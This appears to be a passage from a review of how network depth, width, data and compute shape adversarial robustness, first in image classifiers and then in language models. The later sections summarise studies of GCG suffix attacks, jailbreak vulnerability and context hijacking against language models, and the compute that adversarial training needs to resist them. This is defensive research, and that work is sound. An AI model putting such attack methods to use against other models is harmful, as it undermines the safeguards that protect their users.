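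The recommended range also has a problem with how width is counted. The largest network in *Robust Principles* has 104 million parameters and 7-11-18-1 blocks, and the paper lists widths of 64, 128 and 252 for its first three stages. *RobArch* gives settings for what appears to be the same network that imply 128, 256 and 504 channels, probably because these networks split each 3×3 convolution into two groups and the listed width counts only one. If we count all the channels, as the definition requires, the largest network's width-to-depth ratio is 23 instead of 11.6, and the smallest network's is 18 instead of 9. Both would be outside the recommended range, though still below ResNet-50's 32.

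An uneven network can also have the same average width-to-depth ratio as an even one. For example, stage ratios of 2, 8 and 20 average 10, the same as three stages at 10 each. The average ratio therefore doesn't replace the rule about how many blocks each stage should have.

### Agreement between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rules

The two approaches use different formulas but recommend networks of similar shape. WRN-A1 has 80 channels and 14 blocks in its first stage and 224 channels and 14 blocks in its second, so its width-to-depth ratio is (5.7 + 16)/2, or 10.9. The other three RobustScaling networks have ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, so all four are within the range recommended for ImageNet. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 have much higher ratios, 60 and 35 respectively. The agreement between the two approaches may be partly coincidental, though. If the recommended range was calculated from halved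 channel counts, it should be 15 to 27, and the RobustScaling networks would be deeper and narrower than recommended.

The rules agree most clearly on the last stage, which should have few blocks. They differ on the earlier stages. RobustScaling gives the first two stages equal numbers of blocks, while *RobArch* increases the number from the first stage to the third. These stages aren't really equivalent across the two rules, however, because ImageNet networks start with much larger images and have an extra stage.

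They also differ on how wide the last stage should be. Peng and colleagues applied their rules to CIFAR-10 as well, replacing WRN-28-10 with a network of 14-16-3 blocks and 128, 256 and 512 channels. The widening factor is 8 in every stage, so the last stage is shorter than the others but not relatively narrower, whereas RobustScaling makes it both shorter and narrower. The 14-16-3 network has 33 blocks and widening factors that sum to 24, so its share of depth is 33/(33 + 24), or 0.58, somewhat below the 0.7 that RobustScaling recommends.

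The most important difference is that RobustScaling compares networks with equal FLOPs, while the ImageNet studies compare networks with equal parameter counts. The 14-16-3 network has about as many parameters as WRN-28-10, but its blocks need about 1.8 times as many FLOPs. On CIFAR-10, it and similar networks scored 0.3 to 3.5 points higher than standard WideResNets under AutoAttack. Those gains also reflect new block components, so they don't show how much the shape contributed.

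The studies also disagree on how to scale a network. From WRN-A1 to WRN-A4, depth and width both roughly double. From the smallest to the largest *RobArch* network, the number of blocks grows by a factor of 1.4, from 27 to 37, while the channel counts grow by a factor of about 1.8.

Increasing network size raises robust accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Robust Principles* reports that going from ResNet-50 to WRN-101-2, which has about five times as many parameters, raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.0 points, from 34.96% to 42.00%. On CIFAR-10, the gain from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 is 1.1 points. Even the reshaped ImageNet networks gain 4.8 points from a fourfold increase in parameters. The attack budgets and training methods differ, but a larger network would be expected to help more on a larger and more varied dataset.

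### Later work

Work since 2024 gives the preference for depth some indirect support. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, using the same training compute as an earlier WRN-70-16 with 267 million. The smaller network was about one point more robust under AutoAttack. Its share of depth is 0.62, compared with 0.41 for WRN-70-16. However, the smaller network could process more images for the same compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

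The largest set of adversarially trained architectures doesn't vary the balance of depth and width, so it doesn't test these rules. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained 6,466 architectures on three datasets with three random seeds each, about 58,000 networks in all. The architectures differ in the operations inside a small repeated unit, such as whether a connection is a convolution or an average.

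Some researchers doubt that one fixed rule is enough. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) builds on RobustScaling but argues that the architecture should adapt to the attack scenario. Its method uses reinforcement learning to search for smaller networks within a larger one.

*NERO-Net* (2026) criticizes the earlier studies for looking only at adversarially trained networks, which makes it hard to tell how much robustness comes from the architecture itself. This matters less to someone who plans to use adversarial training. It also criticizes them for tending to examine a single family of networks, usually residual ones, and this criticism applies directly to the scaling rules. Huang, Lu and colleagues say that RobustScaling can scale any architecture, including VGG and DenseNet, but their scaling experiments use only residual networks.

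## Model size alongside data and compute in the largest training runs

The scaling rules for depth and width come from comparing networks trained on the same images. The largest training runs also add images, and since 2020 this has raised robust accuracy more than adding parameters has. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of WRN-70-16 under AutoAttack rose from 57.20% in 2020 to 70.69% in 2023, with no change in depth or width. A larger network still helps, but how much depends on the number and quality of the training images.

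### Very deep networks on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained ResNets with up to 638 layers on ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times what most ImageNet studies use now, and evaluated the models with 2,000-step PGD aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class per image. This attack is easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong class, so the paper's robustness figures aren't comparable with AutoAttack results.

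| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under targeted PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks. It added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy to ordinarily trained networks, which stopped improving at about 200 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually called deep are still too shallow for adversarial training.

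As in the CIFAR-10 width experiments, most of the gain came from classifying more clean images correctly. The share of correct predictions that survived the attack rose only from 68.0% to 69.5%, which accounts for about one of the 4.5 points gained. (The paper's text gives the deepest network 68.7% clean accuracy instead of 67.2%, so the split is approximate.)

Training details mattered at least as much as depth. ResNet-152 scored 20.9% when trained on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when trained on adversarial images alone. Xie and Yuille attributed this gap to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using averages over the whole batch, because clean and adversarial images have different averages. Freezing those averages for the last ten epochs added another 3.0 points, two thirds of the gain from 486 extra layers.

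### Longer training and wider networks

More compute can also go into more passes over the same images. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues compared this with widening the network. Both let a network fit its training images more closely, so one might expect similar effects on test images.

Wider adversarially trained networks were more robust at their best checkpoint, but training to the end reduced robustness at every width. In a WideResNet with a widening factor of 10, accuracy under PGD-10 attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning rate cut and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. Extra compute is therefore of little use for adversarial training if it only goes to more passes over the same data.

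New images worked better. Adding 500,000 of them raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.3% to 59.8%, above the peak of the much wider network. However, test accuracy fluctuated a lot during the run with extra images, so using its highest value overstates the result.

### Extra images for the same network

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks and combined the choices that worked best. Their final method used TRADES, a smooth activation function called SiLU, and weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of their last values. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, and an ordinary classifier supplied their labels. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

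| Training images | Network | Parameters | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | WRN-34-20 | 186 million | 56.86% |
| CIFAR-10 only | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 57.20% |
| With 500,000 extra | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 62.80% |
| With 500,000 extra | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 65.88% |

Training with the extra images improved WRN-70-16 by 8.7 points. With those images, using seven times as many parameters added 3.1 points. The smallest network in the table, trained with the extra images, beats the largest one trained on CIFAR-10 alone by 5.6 points.

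Increasing model size helps even without extra data, though it seems to help more when the training data is richer. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, because the table's 0.34-point gain without extra data comes from a much smaller increase in size. Between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, the gap without extra images was 1.1 points in the TRADES runs by Huang, Lu and colleagues, and 2.6 points with stronger data augmentation.

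The extra images also had to resemble CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues ranked candidate images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to one of the ten classes, then took the top of the list. With plain adversarial training of WRN-28-10, accuracy under a combination of strong attacks was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Images further down the list were probably less relevant.

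They also found that PGD-20 overstated the robustness of one large network. A WRN-70-16 trained with MART and extra images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) avoided the need to find suitable images by generating them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. This brought WRN-70-16 to 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Peng and colleagues then raised the record by 0.38 points, to 71.07%, by changing the architecture.

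### Fitting a scaling law

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training images, whose number they could choose freely because they used a generator. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, using TRADES with λ = 5 and 10-step PGD. Each network saw each image about once.

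They repeated this with images at seven levels of quality, which they varied by changing the generator or the number of steps it took. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be 0 if those statistics matched. The FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

The main form of the law has one term for the network, one for the data and a constant. For perfect images, the fitted version is

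loss = 6.69 / P^0.24 + 9.89 / n^0.23 + 0.48

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under 40 steps of PGD. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger network can remove, and the second is the part that more images can remove. The 0.48 remains however large both become.

Image quality enters by multiplying the second term by (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and the constant by (1 + FID)^0.16. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, this gives

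loss = 6.69 / P^0.24 + 7.53 / n^0.23 + 0.56

Imperfect images thus raise the floor and leave less for additional images to improve.

Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the law's five basic constants to 40 runs on the best images, then held these fixed and fitted the two quality exponents to runs with three other generators. The fitted law also matched runs with two generators they had kept out of the fit. They left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfit large datasets. Including those runs barely changed the constants.

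A second fit converts loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

### The accuracy gained from ten times more compute

TRADES training with a ten-step PGD attack takes as much arithmetic per image as 27 forward passes, compared with about 3 for ordinary training. Each PGD step runs the network forwards and then backwards to the pixels, which is equivalent to two forward passes, so the ten steps account for 20. The attack also needs one forward pass on the clean image. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes and a backward pass equivalent to four.

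A forward pass through these networks takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, if multiplications and additions count separately, because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions. Multiplying 27 by 290 gives roughly the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues use:

training FLOPs = 7,822 × P × n

The largest training run in "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train WRN-94-16, a model with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images. The paper's scaling law can be used to estimate the robust accuracy that ten times as much compute would have produced.

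1. At the actual size, the network term is 0.059, the data term is 0.075 and the constant is 0.561. The loss is 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of 73.6%.
2. The exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost equal, so the best use of ten times more compute is to increase P and n by nearly the same factor. That means about 3.1 times as many parameters (1.1 billion) and 3.2 times as many images (1.6 billion).
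3. Both terms shrink by 24%, to 0.045 and 0.057. The constant doesn't move.
4. The new loss is 0.663, and the accuracy is 76.0%.

Ten times more compute therefore adds about 2.4 points. The next factor of ten adds 1.8, and the one after that 1.4.

The actual network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack is the harder test, the law underestimates the network's robustness by about a point. One likely reason is that this run mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones, which the law doesn't account for.

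Under the same formula, using all the extra compute to enlarge the network to 3.7 billion parameters, with no new images, would add 1.9 points. Using it all for more images would add 2.3 points. Doubling only the network size, from 366 million parameters, would add just 0.7 points.

For the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, the law gives a gain of 2.9 points, close to the 3.1 that Gowal and colleagues measured with extra data. Because its terms are additive, the law gives the same gain for any number of images, but Huang, Lu and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1 points with CIFAR-10 alone. The law describes runs that see each image about once, whereas training on CIFAR-10 alone repeats 50,000 images hundreds of times, and robust overfitting probably reduces the gain from size.

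### Balancing parameters and images

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the balance between model size and data without assuming a formula for the loss. They plotted each run's loss against the compute used so far, then found the lowest loss at each level of compute and the size of the network that achieved it. With a generator whose FID was 1.76, the best number of parameters grew as compute^0.56 and the best number of images as compute^0.43. The loss formula gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52.

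With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. When additional images are poor, it is better to spend more of the budget on the network. The apparent need for very large robust networks may therefore have come partly from a shortage of good images.

The WRN-70-16 that reached 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for its training budget, according to every version of the scaling law. The smaller WRN-82-8 trained on more images with the same compute and reached 71.59%. Another run reached 71.7% without using any real CIFAR-10 images, although the generators had learned from CIFAR-10. The record in 2024 was 73.71%, three points above the WRN-70-16, by a network with 93.68% clean accuracy.

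The optimum is also fairly flat. Halving the network's size and compensating with about 2.2 times as many images raises training compute by only about 10%. This can be worthwhile for a heavily used network, since each prediction then takes half the arithmetic.

These results come from one family of networks on one dataset of tiny images, so the equal split between parameters and images might not hold for ImageNet or other architectures.

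### A flatter curve from 320 smaller runs

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had reached a more pessimistic estimate a few months earlier in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using four sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They varied the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), the number of epochs (100 or 400), and whether the training data included a million generated images. They sorted the runs into 19 bands of training compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve in which accuracy grows like compute^0.01.

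With an exponent of 0.01, ten times more compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so 60% becomes 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times more compute. Electricity use grew like compute^0.95, so ten times more compute took about nine times more electricity. The exponent of 0.01 is rounded from a value between 0.005 and 0.015, so the accuracy gain from ten times more compute could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points.

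Later runs improved much faster than this curve. At 7,822 FLOPs per parameter per image, training a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the one Debenedetti and colleagues trained this way scored 59.92%. The 2024 record run used about 34 times as much compute and scored 73.71%, whereas extending their curve by that factor gives about 62%.

The two studies differ mainly in how they used the extra compute. The 320 runs used it for larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over at most about a million images. The later study used it for larger networks and new images, hundreds of millions of them in the largest run. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that accuracy rose considerably faster with compute when they used generated images, and that network size mattered more in those runs. Their title is accurate about compute in general, but the exponent of 0.01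 shouldn't be read as a property of adversarial training.

Their setup also underperformed for unexplained reasons. They followed a published recipe for WRN-70-16 as closely as they could but got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. This 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute on their own curve. They trained each configuration once, so they couldn't estimate how much results vary between runs.

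### The ceiling and the human comparison

The constant in the scaling law by Bartoldson and colleagues sets a limit on robust accuracy. With perfect images and unlimited compute, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. With images from their best generator, the loss would fall only to 0.56, or about 84% accuracy. They estimate that approaching the 90% limit would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of early 2024.

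To find out why the limit should be below 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research group classified the attacked versions, then the originals, with no time limit on the attacked versions. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%.

Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a different animal. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, and in 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

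The match between the law's limit and the human score is less impressive than it looks. A third version of the law, which fits the effect of poor images better, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%. Both limits also depend on extrapolating a linear relationship between loss and accuracy well beyond the accuracy of any trained network. People misclassified roughly one in nine of the original images, and their accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked ones, so perhaps a third of their errors on attacked images were not caused by the attack.

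The human score also doesn't measure human robustness, because AutoAttack generated the perturbations to fool one particular network, not people. Other studies have found that perturbations designed against robust networks are more likely to fool people too, so attacking a more robust network might produce more invalid images. The finding that some CIFAR-10 test images become invalid at 8/255 seems solid, and it means that no network of any size should be expected to reach 100%, though the exact limit is much less certain.

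### Large networks without adversarial training

A much steeper relation between size and robustness appears in Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their measure was the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. Averaged over six kinds of attack, it followed

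attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀ P

so ten times more parameters lowers it by 13.4 percentage points.

None of the 36 classifiers was adversarially trained, so the formula cannot show how much model size adds to adversarial training. Unlike PGD and AutoAttack, the attacks didn't use the network's gradients or have a perturbation budget. They included random colour changes, overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur and other common corruptions, and artistic renditions. Large networks with ordinary training can be good at recognizing objects behind a grid of shapes and still have almost no resistance to PGD.

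Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on images with geometric patterns, but all three were ResNet-50s, so the results don't show the effect of model size. The fine-tuned networks generalised to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

The formula fits only loosely, even for the networks it covers. It gives a success rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters, but the measured rate was 10.3%. Larger networks in the sample also tended to have more training data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, ten times more parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times more images lowered it by only 0.5. The small effect of data probably reflects its uneven quality. DINOv2-G was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than networks trained on about 155 times as many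 images from the web. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that better images raise the limit on robustness, but in their adversarially trained networks the number of images mattered about as much as the number of parameters.

Compute can also be used when running a model, not only when training it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation on each input can make models considerably more robust if their training has prepared them to use it. When the extra computation improved performance on clean inputs, it did not necessarily improve performance on adversarial ones. The experiments mostly used smaller vision-language models, so it is unclear how far extra computation could replace parameters in a large one.

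## Model size and the cost of adversarial training in language models

Scaling laws for image classifiers predict robust accuracy from parameters, images and compute. The closest equivalent for language models is an estimate of how much compute adversarial training needs, at a given model size, before an attack mostly fails. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimated that this compute grows as roughly the 0.6 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. The estimate comes from a reanalysis of experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024).

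### Adversarial training with text

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but words can't be changed by such small amounts, so attacks on language models usually add a short string of text to the prompt. The attack budget is the length of that string and the number of search steps allowed. The search tries many replacements for the added words and keeps those that push the model towards the wrong answer, often using the model's gradients to choose which replacements to try. The added string is usually gibberish, so it doesn't change the correct answer to the prompt.

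Adversarial training of an image classifier usually starts from random weights. A language model is first pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text, then adversarially trained in a short fine-tuning stage.

Howe and colleagues mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They turned each model into a classifier that chooses between two answers, such as whether an email is spam, and fine-tuned it on 20,000 clean examples. Adversarial training then went in rounds:

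1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. At most 800 are attacked ones, with a preference for recent attacks and those that cause a high loss.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples, then start the next round with a stronger attack.

They measured the attack success rate, again counting only examples that the model classifies correctly without an attack. If a model is right on 98% of clean examples and the attack success rate is 10%, its robust accuracy is about 88%.

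### Fewer examples but more compute

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack called GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found larger Qwen2.5 chat models more resistant to GCG, but it compared only three sizes.

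Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more compute in a larger model, because the arithmetic in every pass through the network grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This increase outweighed the savings from fewer rounds, so larger models needed more compute overall.

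Howe and colleagues found that large models kept any advantage they had at the start but did not widen it. Some of them may therefore have reached the target in fewer rounds because they began closer to it, rather than because they learned faster.

### The 0.60 exponent

Canale used these public results to work out how fast the total compute grows with model size. Canale preregistered the analysis, fixing the method and code before examining the outcomes, although Howe and colleagues had already published the general pattern. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and four tasks, with spam as the main one.

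The cost of a run is all the compute spent on defence, including the search for adversarial examples, up to the first checkpoint that meets two conditions:

- GCG with 128 search steps succeeds on at most 10% of examples, and does so again at the next checkpoint tested.
- Accuracy on clean examples is within two points of where it started.

All 16 spam runs, two for each size, reached the target. Howe and colleagues had tested checkpoints only every few rounds, so each cost is known only to lie between two values, and the fit takes this into account. With P as the number of parameters, the result is

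defence compute ∝ P^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

A model with a billion parameters needs 10^0.60, or about 4.0, times as much defence compute as one with 100 million. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be 2.6 or 6.0. In a separate fit, the number of training examples needed falls with parameter count P as P^(−0.42), so the larger model needs only 0.38 times as many. Each example takes ten times as much compute to process, so the total is 10 × 0.38, or 3.8, times as much, close to the 4.0 from the first fit.

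The exponent describes scaling with parameter count, P. Within Pythia it applies equally to pretraining compute, which is proportional to P because every model saw the same number of tokens. Pretraining the billion-parameter model takes ten times as much compute as pretraining a model a tenth its size, while defending it takes four times as much, so the ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute is 40% of the smaller model's. Across the whole range, that ratio fell from about 0.3% to about 0.03%, although defence compute rose more than thirtyfold, from roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

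The exponent in parameters and the exponent in pretraining compute would differ if larger models in a family also trained on more text. If tokens grew in proportion to P, pretraining compute would grow as P². An exponent of 0.60 in parameters would then be 0.30 in pretraining compute, and the share would fall much faster. It is unknown whether 0.60 would hold in such a family.

### Other tasks and the largest model

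The exponent is below 1 on all four tasks, so defence took up a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grew.

| Task | Sizes | Runs | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost factor for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 |
| Is this film review positive? | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Do these two passwords match? | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 |
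| Which of these words is longer? | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 |

Canale also applied a stricter rule, which widens the intervals to allow for eight analyses and requires the whole interval to lie below 0.9. The word-length task narrowly fails this rule because its interval extends to 0.93. On the spam task, changing the target to 5% or 20%, or testing with a weaker attack, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58. Leaving out the parameters that only convert tokens to vectors gave 0.45.

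To test the spam curve's predictions, Canale refitted it without the 2.6-billion-parameter model. The observed costs of both runs at that size fell within the 95% prediction interval, but this is an easy test to pass. Individual runs typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8, so a 95% interval for a new run extends at least threefold in each direction. The largest model is also only about twice the size of the next largest. Over that step, an exponent of 0.6 predicts a 1.5-fold rise in cost and an exponent of 1 predicts a twofold rise. Two runs are too few to detect that difference. The fitted exponent stays between 0.55 and 0.66 whichever size is left out.

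A bigger problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest models and 5 for the largest, to spend similar compute on each. The attack grew from 8 to 64 search steps over the planned rounds, so by round five the largest models were training against 64 steps and the smallest against only about 13. Canale suggests that this slow build-up made small models appear to need more compute to defend than they do, which would make the exponent too low. A weaker attack also takes less compute to run, which may partly offset this bias. The four smallest models shared a recipe, and their exponent is 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question.

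### Extrapolating to larger models

The exponent may rise with model size. On spam, the fitted curve bends upwards, though the evidence for the bend is weak (p = 0.06). Canale proves that we should expect such a bend if the total cost is a sum of several costs that grow at different rates. Suppose the cost is P^0.3 + 0.01 × P, with P in units of the smallest model. The local exponent is 0.31 at P = 1, where the first term dominates, and 0.90 at P = 10,000, where the second does. A curve fitted to small models here would underestimate the cost for large ones.

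A second study in the same paper covers much larger models and uses one recipe at every size, but it doesn't use adversarial training. Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct other faults, such as choosing false answers or stating risky preferences. The compute needed scaled with model size with an exponent of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky preferences. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59. The exponent for false answers also depended heavily on the models' initial error rates. Over the full range of sizes, it rose from 0.09 to 0.57 when the target was to halve each model's own error rate instead of reaching a fixed 10%. Canale did not repeat that check for adversarial training, where the target is also a fixed 10%.

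### The attacker's costs

An attacker can keep the advantage even as adversarial training takes a smaller share of pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs per prompt to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. None of the models tested had reached that point.

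The exponents also apply only to the kind of attack used in training. In the main experiments, the added text always came at the end of the prompt. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones generally kept less. When it came at the start, no model was reliably robust. When models were trained on random added words, which take much less compute to produce, none reached the 10% target against GCG, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

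### Width and depth in language models

None of these studies shows whether extra parameters should go into width or depth, because they vary total size. The largest Pythia model has both more layers and wider layers than the smallest.

A few studies isolate depth, mostly in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) is the most relevant here, because its transformers are adversarially trained from the start and the input dimension fixes their width. The inputs are vectors from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and the attacker shifts the vector that the model has to classify. Kumano proves that, given enough examples in the prompt, a transformer with enough layers can get arbitrarily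 close to the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve.

How many layers are enough for robust classification depends on how the data's variance differs across directions. The best robust classifier gives less weight to directions in which the data vary more. Each layer in effect multiplies by the data's covariance once more, so a stack of layers can compute a polynomial in the variances, with one coefficient per layer. If the useful directions have three different variances, three layers are enough, because a polynomial with three coefficients can match the three weights the classifier needs. If all the variances are equal, one layer is enough. In tests on artificial data, robust error fell as the number of layers grew.

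In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change the labelled examples in the prompt instead of the input to be classified. Adversarial training made their small transformers much more robust, but adding layers brought no meaningful gain.

Other evidence on depth comes from models without adversarial training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, repeated a true but distracting sentence before a question until the model answered wrongly. This took 2 repetitions for GPT-2 with 12 layers, 8 with 24 layers and 11 with 36 layers. The three models also differ in width, but deeper models were still more resistant in tests at a fixed width. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak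 Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. Taking a model's answers from a middle layer instead of the last made it harder to attack but also less capable.

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) trained models of different depths and widths at three fixed sizes, from 41 to 374 million parameters. Deeper, narrower models predicted text better, with diminishing returns, until they became too narrow. The same design could be used to compare how depth and width affect the robustness of adversarially trained language models, but there seems to be no published experiment that does this.
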